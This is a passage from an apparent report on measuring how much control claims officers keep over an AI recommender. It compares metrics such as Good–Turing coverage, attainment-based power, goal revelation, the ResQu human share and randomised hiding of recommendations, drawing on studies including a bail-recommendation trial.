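More data of the same kind may not settle the matter, because a log contains only paths that somebody took. *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (2016) notes that it is often unrealistic to assume that a log is complete. What a log can support is an estimate of how often new paths will turn up. Alan Turing devised the usual method while working on the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good forgot the details. The *Good–Turing estimate* is

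M₀ ≈ Φ₁ / n

where n is the number of cases, Φ₁ is the number of paths that occur exactly once, and M₀ is the *missing mass*, the probability that the next case follows a path that isn't in the log. One way to see why this works is to remove a single case and check whether its path appears anywhere in the rest of the log. It won't if the path occurred only once. Φ₁/n is therefore the fraction of cases that would have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

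If 12 paths each occur once in a log of 1,000 claims, the probability that the next claim takes a new path is about 1.2%. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) calls the remaining 98.8% the *sample coverage*. A related estimator, Chao1, also uses the number of paths that occur exactly twice. If there are six, the estimate is about 12²/(2 × 6), or 12, unseen paths.

*Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) applies this method to event logs and describes how it can go wrong. A recording error that occurs once looks like a rare path, so a noisy log may never appear complete. A small log may by chance contain no path that occurs exactly once, and so appear complete when it isn't. The basic theory also assumes that cases are independent, which is doubtful if officers tend to repeat what they did with the previous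 claim. *Just Wing It* (2024) reports that, for data where each observation depends on the one before, earlier work had shown the estimate to succeed only under certain conditions.

A more basic limitation for measuring control is that the missing mass is the probability of new paths if people keep behaving as they do now. A path that officers could take but never would, such as approving a claim marked as fraudulent, has a probability of zero and adds nothing to the missing mass. Coverage could therefore be close to 100% without showing whether that path is open. To find out, the office would have to read the software's rules or send test claims through a copy of the system.

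### Power as the probability of attaining goals

A path can be open without people being able to find or use it. Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* accounts for this by basing its measure on attainment. It treats a goal g as a set of states in which the person has what they want. The capability C(g) is the discounted probability that the person would reach one of those states if they pursued g. It is 1 if the goal is already met, and otherwise the discount factor γ times its average value one step later.

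That average uses a model of how the person behaves when pursuing the goal, including their mistakes, whereas relative reachability and POWER assume the best possible policy. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier paper on this measure, lists reasons people fall short of that policy, such as missing information, clumsy execution, cognitive limits and the behaviour of others.

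The person's power combines the capabilities for all the goals on a list:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from conditions that they think a measure of power should meet. Adding an unattainable goal to the list shouldn't change the result. Power over two unconnected situations should be the sum of the power over each, which leads to the logarithm. A choice between two certain outcomes should count for more than a choice between two coin tosses, which requires an exponent ζ above 1, and they suggest 2. A person who can be certain of attaining any one of k goals then has log₂ k bits of power.

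In period C, an officer facing a recommended denial can always attain a denial but can attain an approval only half the time. Without the discount, her attainment-based power is log₂(1² + 0.5²), or 0.32 bits. This equals her channel capacity, but only because the check reverts exactly half of the overrides. If it reverted a fifth of them, her capacity would be 0.62 bits and her attainment-based power would be 0.71 bits.

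The following table compares the measures for claims with a recommended denial, assuming that officers do everything they can to get the outcome they want.

| Measure | Period A | Period B | Period C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reachable outcomes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Loss of relative reachability since A | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| POWER | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Attainment-based power (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0.32 |

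If the assumption is wrong, attainment-based power can also reveal a problem in period B. Suppose interviews showed that officers who want to overturn a denial succeed only one time in four, because they have no time to write the justification. The capability for approval would be 0.25, and power would fall from 1 bit to 0.09. The one-in-four rate can't be found from the log alone, and neither can a workload limit on capacity.

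Adding options can lower attainment-based power, though it cannot lower capacity or a count of outcomes. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who sometimes picks the wrong option by mistake. Suppose this person is 11 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other single option. With 10 options, they get what they want 55% of the time and have 1.6 bits of power. With 40 options, they get it 22% of the time and have 0.95 bits, even though the capacity from choice to outcome has risen from 3.3 to 5.3 bits.

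Near-duplicate goals remain a problem, however, because Heitzig and Potham require neutrality, meaning that power depends only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. If the list contains a separate goal for each combination of decision and letter template, an officer who controls only the template has 3 bits of power. The measure therefore depends on a sensible list of goals, which the office has to draw up itself.

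### How attainment and capacity are related

Capacity makes no reference to goals, and attainment-based power depends on them entirely. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two through *goal revelation*, the mutual information between a person's goal and what then happens. It measures how much an observer could learn about the goal from the course of events alone. Their main theorem puts four quantities in order:

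floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ capacity

Capacity comes last because it is a maximum. Goal revelation can't exceed realised influence, because a goal affects the world only through the person's actions. The difference between the two is the influence of any variation in the actions that the goal doesn't explain, such as hesitation or experimenting, and it is never negative.

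The floor comes from imagining an observer who guesses the person's goal by checking which goal the outcome fulfils. If people attain their goals with an average probability of 75%, this observer guesses correctly at least 75% of the time. *Fano's inequality*, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain the goal G can remain when such a guess is wrong with probability e:

H(G | outcome) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(N − 1)

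N is the number of goals, and h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. Goal revelation is log₂ N minus the remaining uncertainty about the goal, so people who reliably attain their goals must also reveal them. The argument assumes that all goals are equally likely and that no outcome fulfils two of them.

Suppose officers in period C want to approve half of the claims the AI recommends denying. They attain their goal 75% of the time, which gives a floor of 1 − h(0.25), or 0.19 bits. Goal revelation and realised influence are both 0.31 bits, and capacity is 0.32 bits.

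None of the inequalities holds in reverse. In one counterexample, a person has three steps, a board with seven switches and four goals, each of which is to enter a particular room. One assistant leaves the switches working but locks the doors. At each step the person can flip one switch or do nothing, which makes eight distinguishable choices, or 3 bits. Over three steps, that gives a capacity of 9 bits, yet the person can't attain any of the four goals.

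A second assistant unlocks the doors and disables the switches. The person can now enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay outside, which makes 13 possible histories and a capacity of 3.7 bits. The person can attain every goal, but an analyst who ranked the assistants by capacity would choose the one that locks the doors, and adding more switches widens the gap in capacity without limit. Somebody might care about the switches, but then the switches belong on the list of goals, so the analyst still needs such a list.

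The other counterexample is the interface with crossed wires, where swapping the outcomes cuts attainment from 90% to zero. The remaining 10% of attempts end in a failure that looks the same for both goals. Before the swap, an observer learns one bit from each success and nothing from a failure, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. After the swap, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits because each swapped outcome identifies one goal, but the floor falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

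This example assumes that the person's behaviour stays the same. Real users who saw the outcomes would soon learn to press the other button.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also measured how closely the scores agree in situations not designed to separate them. In their simulated environments, users pursued their goals without randomness, so goal revelation equalled realised influence, and both agreed with capacity on the best state equally often.

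| Scores compared | Pairs of states ranked the same way | Same state ranked highest |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity and goal revelation | about 88% | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and the floor | about 81% | 41.8% |

This agreement on the best state is stronger than the paper's comparison to a coin flip suggests, because two unrelated scores would pick the same state out of 50 only 2% of the time. The state with the highest floor was, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. However, the simulations favoured agreement, because every outcome was somebody's goal and no outcomes were swapped. Agreement also weakened as the number of actions and outcomes grew, and a real office has far more of both than the eight actions and five outcomes in the main simulation.

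### A floor that a log can supply

The floor from attainment needs to know how well people would do at goals they may never have held, which no log records. The monitor that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose for deployed systems uses a second floor, which needs only the rate P at which people achieve the goal they are pursuing and the average number K of listed goals that a case fulfils. With N goals on the list, the *satisfaction floor* is

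goal revelation ≥ d(P ‖ K/N)

d(p ‖ q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

K/N is the success rate we would expect if goals had nothing to do with outcomes, as when we check each case against a goal picked at random from the list. The relative entropy d measures how far the actual success rate is from that chance rate, and is zero when the two are equal. Any difference means that outcomes depend on goals and therefore carry some information about them. Unlike the floor from attainment, this floor holds even when goals overlap.

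Suppose a claims officer may want to pay a claim in full, pay it in part, refuse it, or close the file within a day. Every claim ends in exactly one of the first three ways, and a fifth of claims also close within a day. Then N is 4, K is 1.2, and the chance rate is 30%.

| Pursued goals achieved (P) | Satisfaction floor (bits) |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.15 |
| 60% | 0.28 |
| 30% | 0 |
| 5.4% | 0.28 |
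| 0% | 0.51 |

The floor falls to zero as P drops to 30%, then rises as P drops further. The floor is higher for officers who never get what they want than for officers who succeed 60% of the time, because reliably missing a goal also reveals what the goal was. If the office published only the floor, a drop in P from 60% to zero would look like an improvement, so the office has to report P as well.

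K is worth reporting too. If officers always achieve their goal but the average claim fulfils 3.6 of the four goals, the floor is only 0.15 bits. The officers succeed mostly because almost any outcome would have satisfied them.

The office can calculate K from the payment records and timestamps once it has written down what counts as fulfilling each goal. P also requires goal labels, which a claims log lacks. The theorem assumes that each case has one goal and that all goals are equally common. Since real goals won't be equally common, an analyst should calculate both averages separately for each goal's cases and then weight the goals equally.

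An easy substitute for labels is to assume officers want whatever they click. With only approval and denial on the list, N is 2 and K is 1. Officers then achieve their goals 100% of the time in periods A and B and 90% in period C, so the floor falls from 1 bit to 0.53. This drop would be enough to detect the automated check, provided the log includes the final outcome.

But the substitute can't detect deference. If an officer wanted to approve a claim but gave in after seeing a recommended denial, she would be counted as having wanted the denial and achieved it. The label has to record what she wanted before she saw the recommendation, so the office would have to ask her before showing it, at least for a random sample of claims.

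Even good labels can deteriorate once something depends on them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against training an AI system to raise the floor, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement. Managers accountable for P could likewise raise it by encouraging officers to record only goals that the AI was likely to grant.

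## The human share of observed outcomes

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes an influence metric that doesn't require a model of what each click does, as channel capacity does, or a list of goals, as attainment does. Douer and Meyer were thinking mainly of autonomous weapons. Governments promise to keep a human in the loop when such weapons use lethal force, and Douer and Meyer wanted to know how much that human contributes to what happens. They calculate how much of the variation in outcomes the automated system accounts for and count the rest as the human's contribution.

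The model divides a decision into four stages. First, the person and the system each acquire information, and they may observe different things. Second, each analyses its information and assigns probabilities to the possible situations. Third, each selects an action. Fourth, the workflow implements an action Z, which may be the person's choice, the system's choice or some combination of the two. Information can pass between the person and the system during this process, as when a claims officer reads a recommendation before deciding.

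The *human share* is

share = H(Z | system variables) / H(Z)

The system variables are everything the system acquired, inferred and selected. The human share is the fraction of the uncertainty about the action that remains once one knows all of them. If the share is 0, the system variables determine the action. If it is 1, they don't help to predict the action at all. An officer who reversed every recommendation would have a share of 0, just like one who followed every recommendation, because in both cases the recommendation determines the action.

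### The share in the claims office

The office approves half of its claims in every period, so H(Z) is 1 bit and the share equals its numerator. In period A, an analyst who knows the recommendation still has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, because there is a 20% chance that the outcome differs from the recommendation.

| Period | Outcomes that differ from the recommendation | Human share |
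|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.72 |
| B | 4% | 0.24 |
| C | 10% | 0.47 |

In A and B, the share equals realised influence. In C, realised influence is 0.27 bits, and the other 0.20 bits come from the automated check, which reverts overrides at random. Douer and Meyer assume no noise inside the workflow, so any remaining uncertainty must come from the person. The check violates this assumption, so its random reversals count as part of the officers' contribution.

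Recording more detail in the log can lower the share even when nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose the check draws a revert-or-not flag for every claim, including those where the officer accepted the recommendation, and the log records the flag. For the half of claims with a "revert" flag, the outcome always matches the recommendation, so no uncertainty remains. For the other half, officers decide as they did in period A, which leaves 0.72 bits. The average is 0.36 bits, so the share falls from 0.47 to 0.36.

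If the software writes a flag only when there is an override to consider, the human share falls to 0, because the flag's presence shows that the officer overrode the recommendation and its value shows whether the override stood. An analyst therefore has to make sure that the "system" fields don't indirectly record the officer's action.

Case data can have a similar effect. The definition covers everything the system acquired, but the table uses only the recommendation. Suppose the officers in period A overrode every recommendation on water damage claims, a fifth of the total, and no others. If the AI had read the type of damage, that field and the recommendation would together determine every outcome. The share would be 0, even though officers had reversed 200 decisions. The share doesn't count human judgement that follows a consistent rule if the AI has the facts that the rule uses. Including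 more of the system's data can never raise the true share, so the figures in the table are upper limits.

The share also depends on the mix of claims. If the AI recommended approval for 900 claims instead of 500 and officers still overrode 4% of each kind of recommendation, the share would be 0.43 instead of 0.24. Officers would override no more often than before, but outcomes would be more predictable, so the same overrides would make up a larger fraction of the uncertainty.

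### The share of a perfectly rational person

Douer and Meyer also calculate a *theoretical* share, the share a perfectly rational person would have. They treat the person and the system as two imperfect detectors that distinguish real targets from false ones. A detector's sensitivity is the distance, in standard deviations, between its average readings for real and false targets.

In these calculations, a rational person's share is below 20% when the system is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and close to 0 when it is more than three times as sensitive. When the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40–60% if their sensitivity is high and 60–80% if it is low, because poor advice adds little to what the person already knows. These figures apply only if the system's designers and the person weigh errors the same way. If they don't, a rational person relies less on the system,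 even if it is very accurate.

The model predicts a fall like the one in period B, from 0.72 to 0.24, if the AI has become much more accurate than the officers. A low share alone is therefore not evidence of excessive reliance on the AI. A share well below the model's prediction would be, but to calculate that prediction the office would need to know how accurate the officers and the AI are separately.

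The model also assigns the same share to a person who must approve each action and to one who can only stop actions that would otherwise go ahead, provided they make the same choices. Douer and Meyer note that the model leaves out time, which could matter a great deal to someone with only seconds to intervene.

### What people did in the laboratory

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model on students playing factory inspectors. Each trial showed a rectangle, and the student had to accept or reject the item it represented. Defective items tended to be taller, but the two ranges of heights overlapped. A small square turned red or green to show the system's verdict. Students gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

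The first experiment had 60 students. Half did a hard version of the task (a sensitivity of 1) and half did an easier one (2.3). Everyone did 100 trials with a weak system and 100 with a strong one. The weak system flagged 69% of defective items and 31% of intact ones, and the strong system flagged 87% and 13%. The first 50 trials with each system were mainly for learning.

In the second experiment, Douer and Meyer gave 30 other students the hard version and two strong systems. One system used the same threshold as before. The other was set to be overcautious, so it caught almost every defect but also flagged 65% of the intact items.

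| Person | System | Theoretical share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong | 12% | 43% |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong but overcautious | 73% | 85% |

The correlation between the predicted and measured shares is 0.98, and Douer and Meyer conclude that the model can predict behaviour. The model clearly predicts which conditions will have higher shares. But a correlation can be high even when the predictions are far off, and here the measured share rose by only about 0.6 percentage points for each one-point rise in the predicted share.

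The largest error came when weak participants worked with the strong system. Their share was nearly four times the theoretical share because they overestimated their own ability and gave the system too little weight. They reached a sensitivity of 2.0 with the system, but the system alone reached 2.3, so they would have done better to copy its answer every time. In this case a higher human share went with worse decisions, and an organisation that set a minimum share as a target might get more bad decisions.

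Participants also rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7. Weak participants gave themselves an average of 4.3 with the weak system and 2.5 with the strong one, while strong participants gave themselves 4.9 and 3.9. Across the six conditions, these ratings correlated with the measured shares at 0.94. Douer and Meyer say that people judged their contribution quite accurately. But a rating of 2.5 doesn't correspond to any particular percentage, so the data show only that people knew when they were contributing more or less. In a further analysis, the ratings depended more on how good people thought the system was than on their measured share, which is a reason for caution with surveys of autonomy at work.

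An observer may judge the human contribution differently from the person doing the task. Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One’s Own or Another Person’s Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, repeated the hard version with 30 pairs of students, one working and one watching. The workers' shares were again above the theoretical values, at 81% with the weak system and 49% with the strong one. Workers' ratings of the human contribution dropped from 4.5 to 2.5 between the two systems, but observers' ratings dropped only from 4.2 to 3.1. If managers resemble these observers, they may underestimate how much less their staff contribute after the office installs a better system.

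All three groups were students, mostly in engineering, who found out after every trial whether they had been right. A claims officer may never find out whether a refused claim was genuine, so she has far less chance to learn how much to trust the AI.

### Looking back at past decisions

The theoretical share is a prediction for a given design. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes measures for events that have already happened. For a repeated task, the paper uses the same ratio but estimates its probabilities from the record, as in the claims office.

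Calculating the human share from a log requires *stationarity*, meaning that the probabilities stay the same throughout the period, and a log long enough to estimate them. Suppose an office's log covers 1,000 claims with 20% overrides, followed by 1,000 with 4%. An analyst who pools them finds 12% overrides and a share of 0.53, which hides the decline and is higher than 0.48, the average of the two separate shares. Douer and Meyer recommend restricting the calculation to stable periods, or repeating it at different times to see whether the result settles. An office looking for slow change has to use windows short enough to be roughly stable, so each window will contain fewer claims.

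In a single past event, each variable has only one value, so there are no frequencies from which to calculate entropy. Douer and Meyer replace the ratio with two scores. The first compares three sets of probabilities for what the true situation was: one based on the system's information alone (S), one on the person's own information (P), and one on both (B).

information share = D(B, S) / [D(B, S) + D(B, P)]

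D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical sets of probabilities and 1 for sets that share no possible outcome. If the combined probabilities are the same as the system's, the person's information added nothing and the score is 0.

In their worked example, a warning system reports a problem, and its record implies a 72% probability that the problem is real. The person's own observation implies a probability of only 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%, which is much closer to the person's figure than to the system's, so the information share is 79%, even though the system is more accurate on average.

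The second score, *reasonability*, rates the action that the person took:

reasonability = e^(expected value of the chosen action − expected value of the best action)

The probability of a real problem was 8%, so dismissing the warning was the best action and its reasonability is 1. The problem turned out to be real and the person suffered a large loss, but neither score changes. Scores that don't depend on the outcome are useful in an inquiry, because people tend to judge a decision by how it turned out.

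Both scores have weaknesses in practice. The first needs the probabilities that the person's own information would have supported, which a workflow log doesn't contain. Douer and Meyer calculate them for an ideal reasoner, so the score is a benchmark rather than a record of what the person thought. The second depends on the unit of value. An action that is €1 worse than the best one has a reasonability of 0.37 if the analyst counts in euros, but almost exactly 0 in cents.

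### A coin-tosser, a careful officer and a designer

If an officer ignored both the file and the recommendation and decided each claim by tossing a coin, the human share would be 1, the highest possible value, because the recommendation would not help predict the outcome. This value would be correct in a causal sense, since her tosses would decide every claim, but human judgement would not be in control of the office. Her goal revelation, the information that outcomes carry about what a person wanted, would be 0.

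A second officer reads every file and decides each claim before looking at the AI's recommendation. She and the AI are both accurate and agree on 990 of 1,000 claims. On the other ten, five of each kind, she keeps her own decision, and her share is 0.08. A colleague who never opens a file and accepts every recommendation, apart from ten accidental clicks, has the same share. The ratio uses only the recommendation and the outcome, so it cannot distinguish agreement from deference.

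The careful officer's figure is low because the ratio excludes from the human share everything that both her unaided decisions and the AI's recommendations could predict. Her unaided decisions would predict every outcome, and the AI's recommendations predict nearly all of them.

*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) makes the opposite choice. It measures the fraction of the information in an AI-written text that the human's prompt accounts for, and credits all of that fraction to the human. Human judges picked the higher-scoring text as the one with the larger human contribution in 96% of 1,500 pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1.

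A ratio of this kind, applied to the careful officer's unaided decisions, would give her a share of 1. But it would give a share of 0.28 to an officer who privately disagreed with 20% of recommendations and then followed all of them, because her private opinions would still partly predict the outcomes. The choice makes more sense for writing, where the prompt comes first and causes the text. In a claims office, neither ratio can replace a comparison with cases where officers decide without seeing the advice.

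The third person is the manager who designed the process. She chose which claims go to the AI, wrote the policy it applies and set its threshold for suspecting fraud. If these settings stay fixed during the period, they add nothing to the variation in outcomes, so a measure based on variation can't detect them. Any effect they have comes through the AI's recommendations, which count as the system's share. Her share would therefore be 0 even if moving the threshold once turned 200 approvals into denials.

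*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which discusses AI-assisted research in information theory, raises the same difficulty for mathematical proofs. A person may reformulate a problem so that an AI can prove a lemma, then use that lemma to finish the proof. The paper argues that a percentage split has no stable meaning unless it is clear what the percentages measure, and it recommends describing the roles instead.

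Douer and Meyer would answer that their measure concerns only the person's unique causal contribution. They distinguish this from the duties of a role, legal liability and moral responsibility, and write that they "do not prescribe, recommend or criticize" ways of involving people. On this view, the careful officer's low share means that the office would have reached nearly the same outcomes by following the AI alone, and is not a criticism of her.

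A study of a cheese factory shows why contribution and blame should be kept apart. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines an alert that tells an operator when a milk tank is empty and ready for cleaning. The alert is correct 99.975% of the time, and the operator's own impression is right about 90% of the time. Even when the operator suspects a false alarm, obeying the alert has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with about 750 for going to look. A rational operator therefore always obeys, and the operator's share of the outcome is 0.

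The researchers then described to five respondents a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The shift supervisor, finance chief, quality manager and a production worker held the operator fully responsible, but a control-room operator disagreed. The paper calls their answers anecdotal.

People may not think of responsibility as something to divide between a human and an AI. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, participants read about a legal decision with low, moderate or high AI involvement and rated each party's responsibility on a seven-point scale. Between low and high involvement, the human's average rating fell from 5.56 to 3.87, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 4.76. The combined rating therefore increased, whereas shares of responsibility would always add up to the same total.

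The reply works well against the complaint that a low share is unfair to a careful officer. But Douer and Meyer also offer the share as a way to quantify "meaningful human control", and the reply is less convincing as a defence of that use. They assume that meaningful control requires some causal contribution. This doesn't imply that more contribution means more control, as the coin-tosser shows, or that a tiny contribution is unimportant. An officer who reverses one recommendation in 1,000 has a share of about 0.01, whether she corrected a trivial error or prevented a disaster.

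The ratio also doesn't justify the word "causal". It measures how well the system variables predict the outcome, and coin tosses by either the officers or the automated check can make prediction harder. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) instead starts from a causal model and compares an action with an alternative that the person or the AI could have taken. This requires estimating what would have happened under the alternative, which the human share was designed to avoid.

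## Counterfactual influence: what would have happened otherwise

An AI that only gives recommendations affects a claim through the officer who reads them. Two effects therefore determine who controls the outcome: that of the officer's action on the outcome, and that of the recommendation on the officer's action. For a claim that the AI recommends denying, the first is

effect of action = P(approved | do(override)) − P(approved | do(accept))

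In periods A and B, an override always produces an approval and accepting never does, so this effect is 1. In period C half of the overrides fail, so it is 0.5. The second effect is

effect of advice = P(agree | do(show)) − P(agree | do(hide))

An officer "agrees" with the AI when their decision matches its recommendation, even if the software stored the recommendation without displaying it. In period B, the officers agreed with the AI on 96% of claims. They saw every recommendation, so the log has no data on the second term, the rate at which they would have agreed without advice. That rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the effect of advice could be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.96.

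The first effect shows the loss of control in period C but would not show one in period B, where the AI may have been determining what the officers did. The human share fell in both periods, so that measure could not distinguish these cases.

### Which claims officers override

Even the first effect is harder to estimate than the claims office example suggests, because officers choose which claims to override. Suppose the automated check in period C reverted all overrides on claims above €5,000 instead of reverting overrides at random, and half of the overrides concerned such claims. The average effect would still be 0.5. Once officers noticed, they might override only small claims. Every override in the log would then stand, and the estimated effect would rise to 1, although officers still had no say over large claims. Splitting the log by claim size would at least show that nobody overrides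 large claims any more, which is a failure of overlap.

Outcomes that the office learns about later, such as whether an approved claim was fraudulent, raise the further problem of *confounding*, where an unrecorded factor affects both the action and the outcome. Officers in period A approved 100 claims that the AI had recommended denying. If only five of these turned out to be fraudulent, that wouldn't show that the office could have approved the other 400 recommended denials with the same low rate of fraud. The officers may have overridden those 100 because a phone call to the garage, which the log doesn't record, had confirmed the damage.

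There is evidence that people act on information an algorithm lacks. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied academic advisers at Georgia State University, who had software that predicted which students were at risk. Five advisers logged 5,269 meetings and recorded which of 20 interventions they used in each, such as telling a student to correct a schedule or see an instructor. Five of the 20 interventions were still associated with students' later grades or persistence after the researchers accounted for the data available to an algorithm. On that basis, they estimate that advisers plausibly used context the algorithm lacked to target two in three of their interventions. The advisers' written comments mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances.

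Passing this test is necessary for expertise but doesn't prove it. An adviser who sends discouraged students to a tutor will produce a link between tutoring and poor grades, whether or not the tutor helps. Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone cannot establish that an adviser targeted an action expertly. The historical risk predictions were also no longer available for their study, which is a familiar gap.

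### Hiding the recommendation at random

Measuring the effect of advice requires decisions made without it, and an office can arrange for some. Suppose that in period B the software hides its recommendation on a random 10% of claims but still stores it, so officers decide these 100 claims without help. Because these claims are chosen at random, they should resemble the other 900 on average, even in characteristics that nobody recorded.

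| Disagreement with AI, advice hidden | Disagreement with AI, advice shown | Claims with deference when advice is shown |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 16–20% |
| 4% | 4% | 0–4% |

In the first row, officers would have disagreed with the AI on a fifth of claims but mostly gave way once they saw its recommendation. In the second, they rarely overrode the AI because they rarely disagreed with it. Both explanations fit the ordinary log from period B. A sample of 100 hidden claims is enough to distinguish them, but too small to distinguish 6% from 4%.

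The last column gives ranges because no officer in the experiment decides the same claim both with and without seeing the recommendation. In the first row, officers override the recommendation on 4% of claims. Deference is 16% if they would have disagreed with the recommendation on all of those claims without seeing it, and 20% if seeing it provoked every one of those disagreements.

If officers instead recorded what they wanted before seeing the recommendation, as attainment measures require, the office could identify deference in individual claims. But writing down a preference first may make officers less willing to change their minds, so the procedure could reduce the deference it is meant to measure.

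### A trial in a criminal court

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit money to be released (cash bail) or can leave on a written promise (a signature bond). A risk score called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to predict whether the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the prediction into a recommendation. The researchers calculated the score and recommendation in every case but showed them to the judge in a random half. The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests.

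| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge follows a recommendation of cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Judge follows a recommendation of a signature bond | 85% | 89% |
| Judge agrees with the recommendation overall | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge imposes cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Showing the recommendation raised agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. The share of people given cash bail hardly changed, because the recommendation pushed some decisions towards cash bail and others away from it. A court that monitored only its overall cash bail rate would have concluded that the recommendation had no influence.

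The trial also tested whether the influence improved decisions. This is hard to measure because nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues get around this by comparing the cases where the judge saw the recommendation with those where she didn't. Random assignment makes the proportion of people who would behave well on a signature bond the same in both groups, apart from chance. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of these people when she sees the recommendation, she must be imposing unnecessary cash bail on correspondingly fewer of them. The researchers can therefore estimate the difference in errors between the groups, but not the total number in either.

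The study found no significant difference in the judge's accuracy with and without the score. The trial never tested the score on its own, so the study calculated the best and worst results consistent with the data. Even in the best case, following the score alone would have led to significantly more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did. So the advice influenced the judge without making her measurably more accurate. An office that finds that advice has a large effect on its officers' decisions can't assume that the advice is better than their own judgement.

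### Officers who have already changed

Hiding the recommendation on one claim doesn't undo the influence of the hundreds the officer has already read. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, of which only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over time. It proposes measuring four effects on the quality of decisions at a given moment.

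| Effect | People compared |
|---|---|
| Global | Those who have always had advice, and those who never have |
| Immediate | Those getting advice for the first time, and those who never have |
| Habituation | Those who have always had advice, and those getting it for the first time |
| Skilling | Those who had advice until now and have just lost it, and those who never had it |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. If advice helps at first but the habituation effect is negative, people may have become too trusting or started to ignore good recommendations. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing people to find out which. A negative skilling effect means people now make worse decisions on their own than they would have if they had never had the AI.

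The skilling effect complicates the reassuring result for period B. Officers who disagree with hidden recommendations only 4% of the time may have disagreed 20% of the time before the AI arrived, then learned to make the decisions it would recommend. The disagreement rate on claims with hidden recommendations would be the same if the officers had always agreed with the AI this often. Such a change in the officers' judgment could be training or the loss of an independent check, depending on whether the AI's recommendations are good.

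Habituation also biases trials that randomise case by case. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people follow advice more readily the more of it they have recently seen. A long trial then misjudges the global effect on accuracy by

bias = −(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β

Here p is the share of cases with advice, μ is the AI's accuracy and β is the strength of habituation. If μ is 0.8 and β is 0.2, a trial that hides half of the recommendations understates the benefit of advice by 6 percentage points. Hiding only a tenth reduces the error to 1.2 points, because the officers' experience stays close to normal work. However, this model assumes no skilling effect.

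To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising decision-makers instead of cases. Some would always have advice, some never, and the rest would gain or lose it at staggered times. This avoids the bias but needs many people. In their simulations of this model, this design estimated the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation only with more than about 175 decision-makers when habituation was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak. Most claims offices are too small for that, but one could still keep a few new officers off the AI for some months and compare their decisions with their colleagues' decisions on hidden claims.

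### Random variation that already exists

Some AI systems can produce different recommendations from the same file because they generate text partly at random. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) shows how to use this variation to estimate causal effects without running a separate experiment. For each case, the log must also record an alternative output that the system could have shown but didn't, and how probable that output was relative to the one shown.

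The method is intended for chatbots and online shops, but it would also work in a claims office. The analyst would select the claims for which one of the two logged outputs recommends approval and the other denial. Hidden facts about a claim may have influenced which two outputs the system considered, but given that pair, chance decided which one the officer saw. If both outputs were equally probable, the analyst can compare approval rates directly. For example, if officers approve 70% of these claims after seeing the approval and 45% after seeing the denial, the advice changes the decision on a net 25% of them. If the probabilities were unequal, the analyst would give more weight to cases in which the officer saw the less probable output.

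This estimate covers only claims for which the AI could have recommended either approval or denial, because a claim it would always recommend denying provides no comparison. The covered claims are probably borderline, and officers may also be easiest to sway on them. The method compares the effects of opposite recommendations, so it can't show what officers would have decided without the AI. It also measures the effect of denial recommendations as the AI writes them. If they are longer and sound more confident than its approval recommendations, the measured effect includes the influence of length and tone.

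### Bounds when there is no new experiment

Without random variation in advice, an analyst can still work out the range of deference rates that the data allow. For period B, that range runs from none of the claims to 96% of them, which is too wide to be useful. Narrowing it requires assumptions about how people behave.

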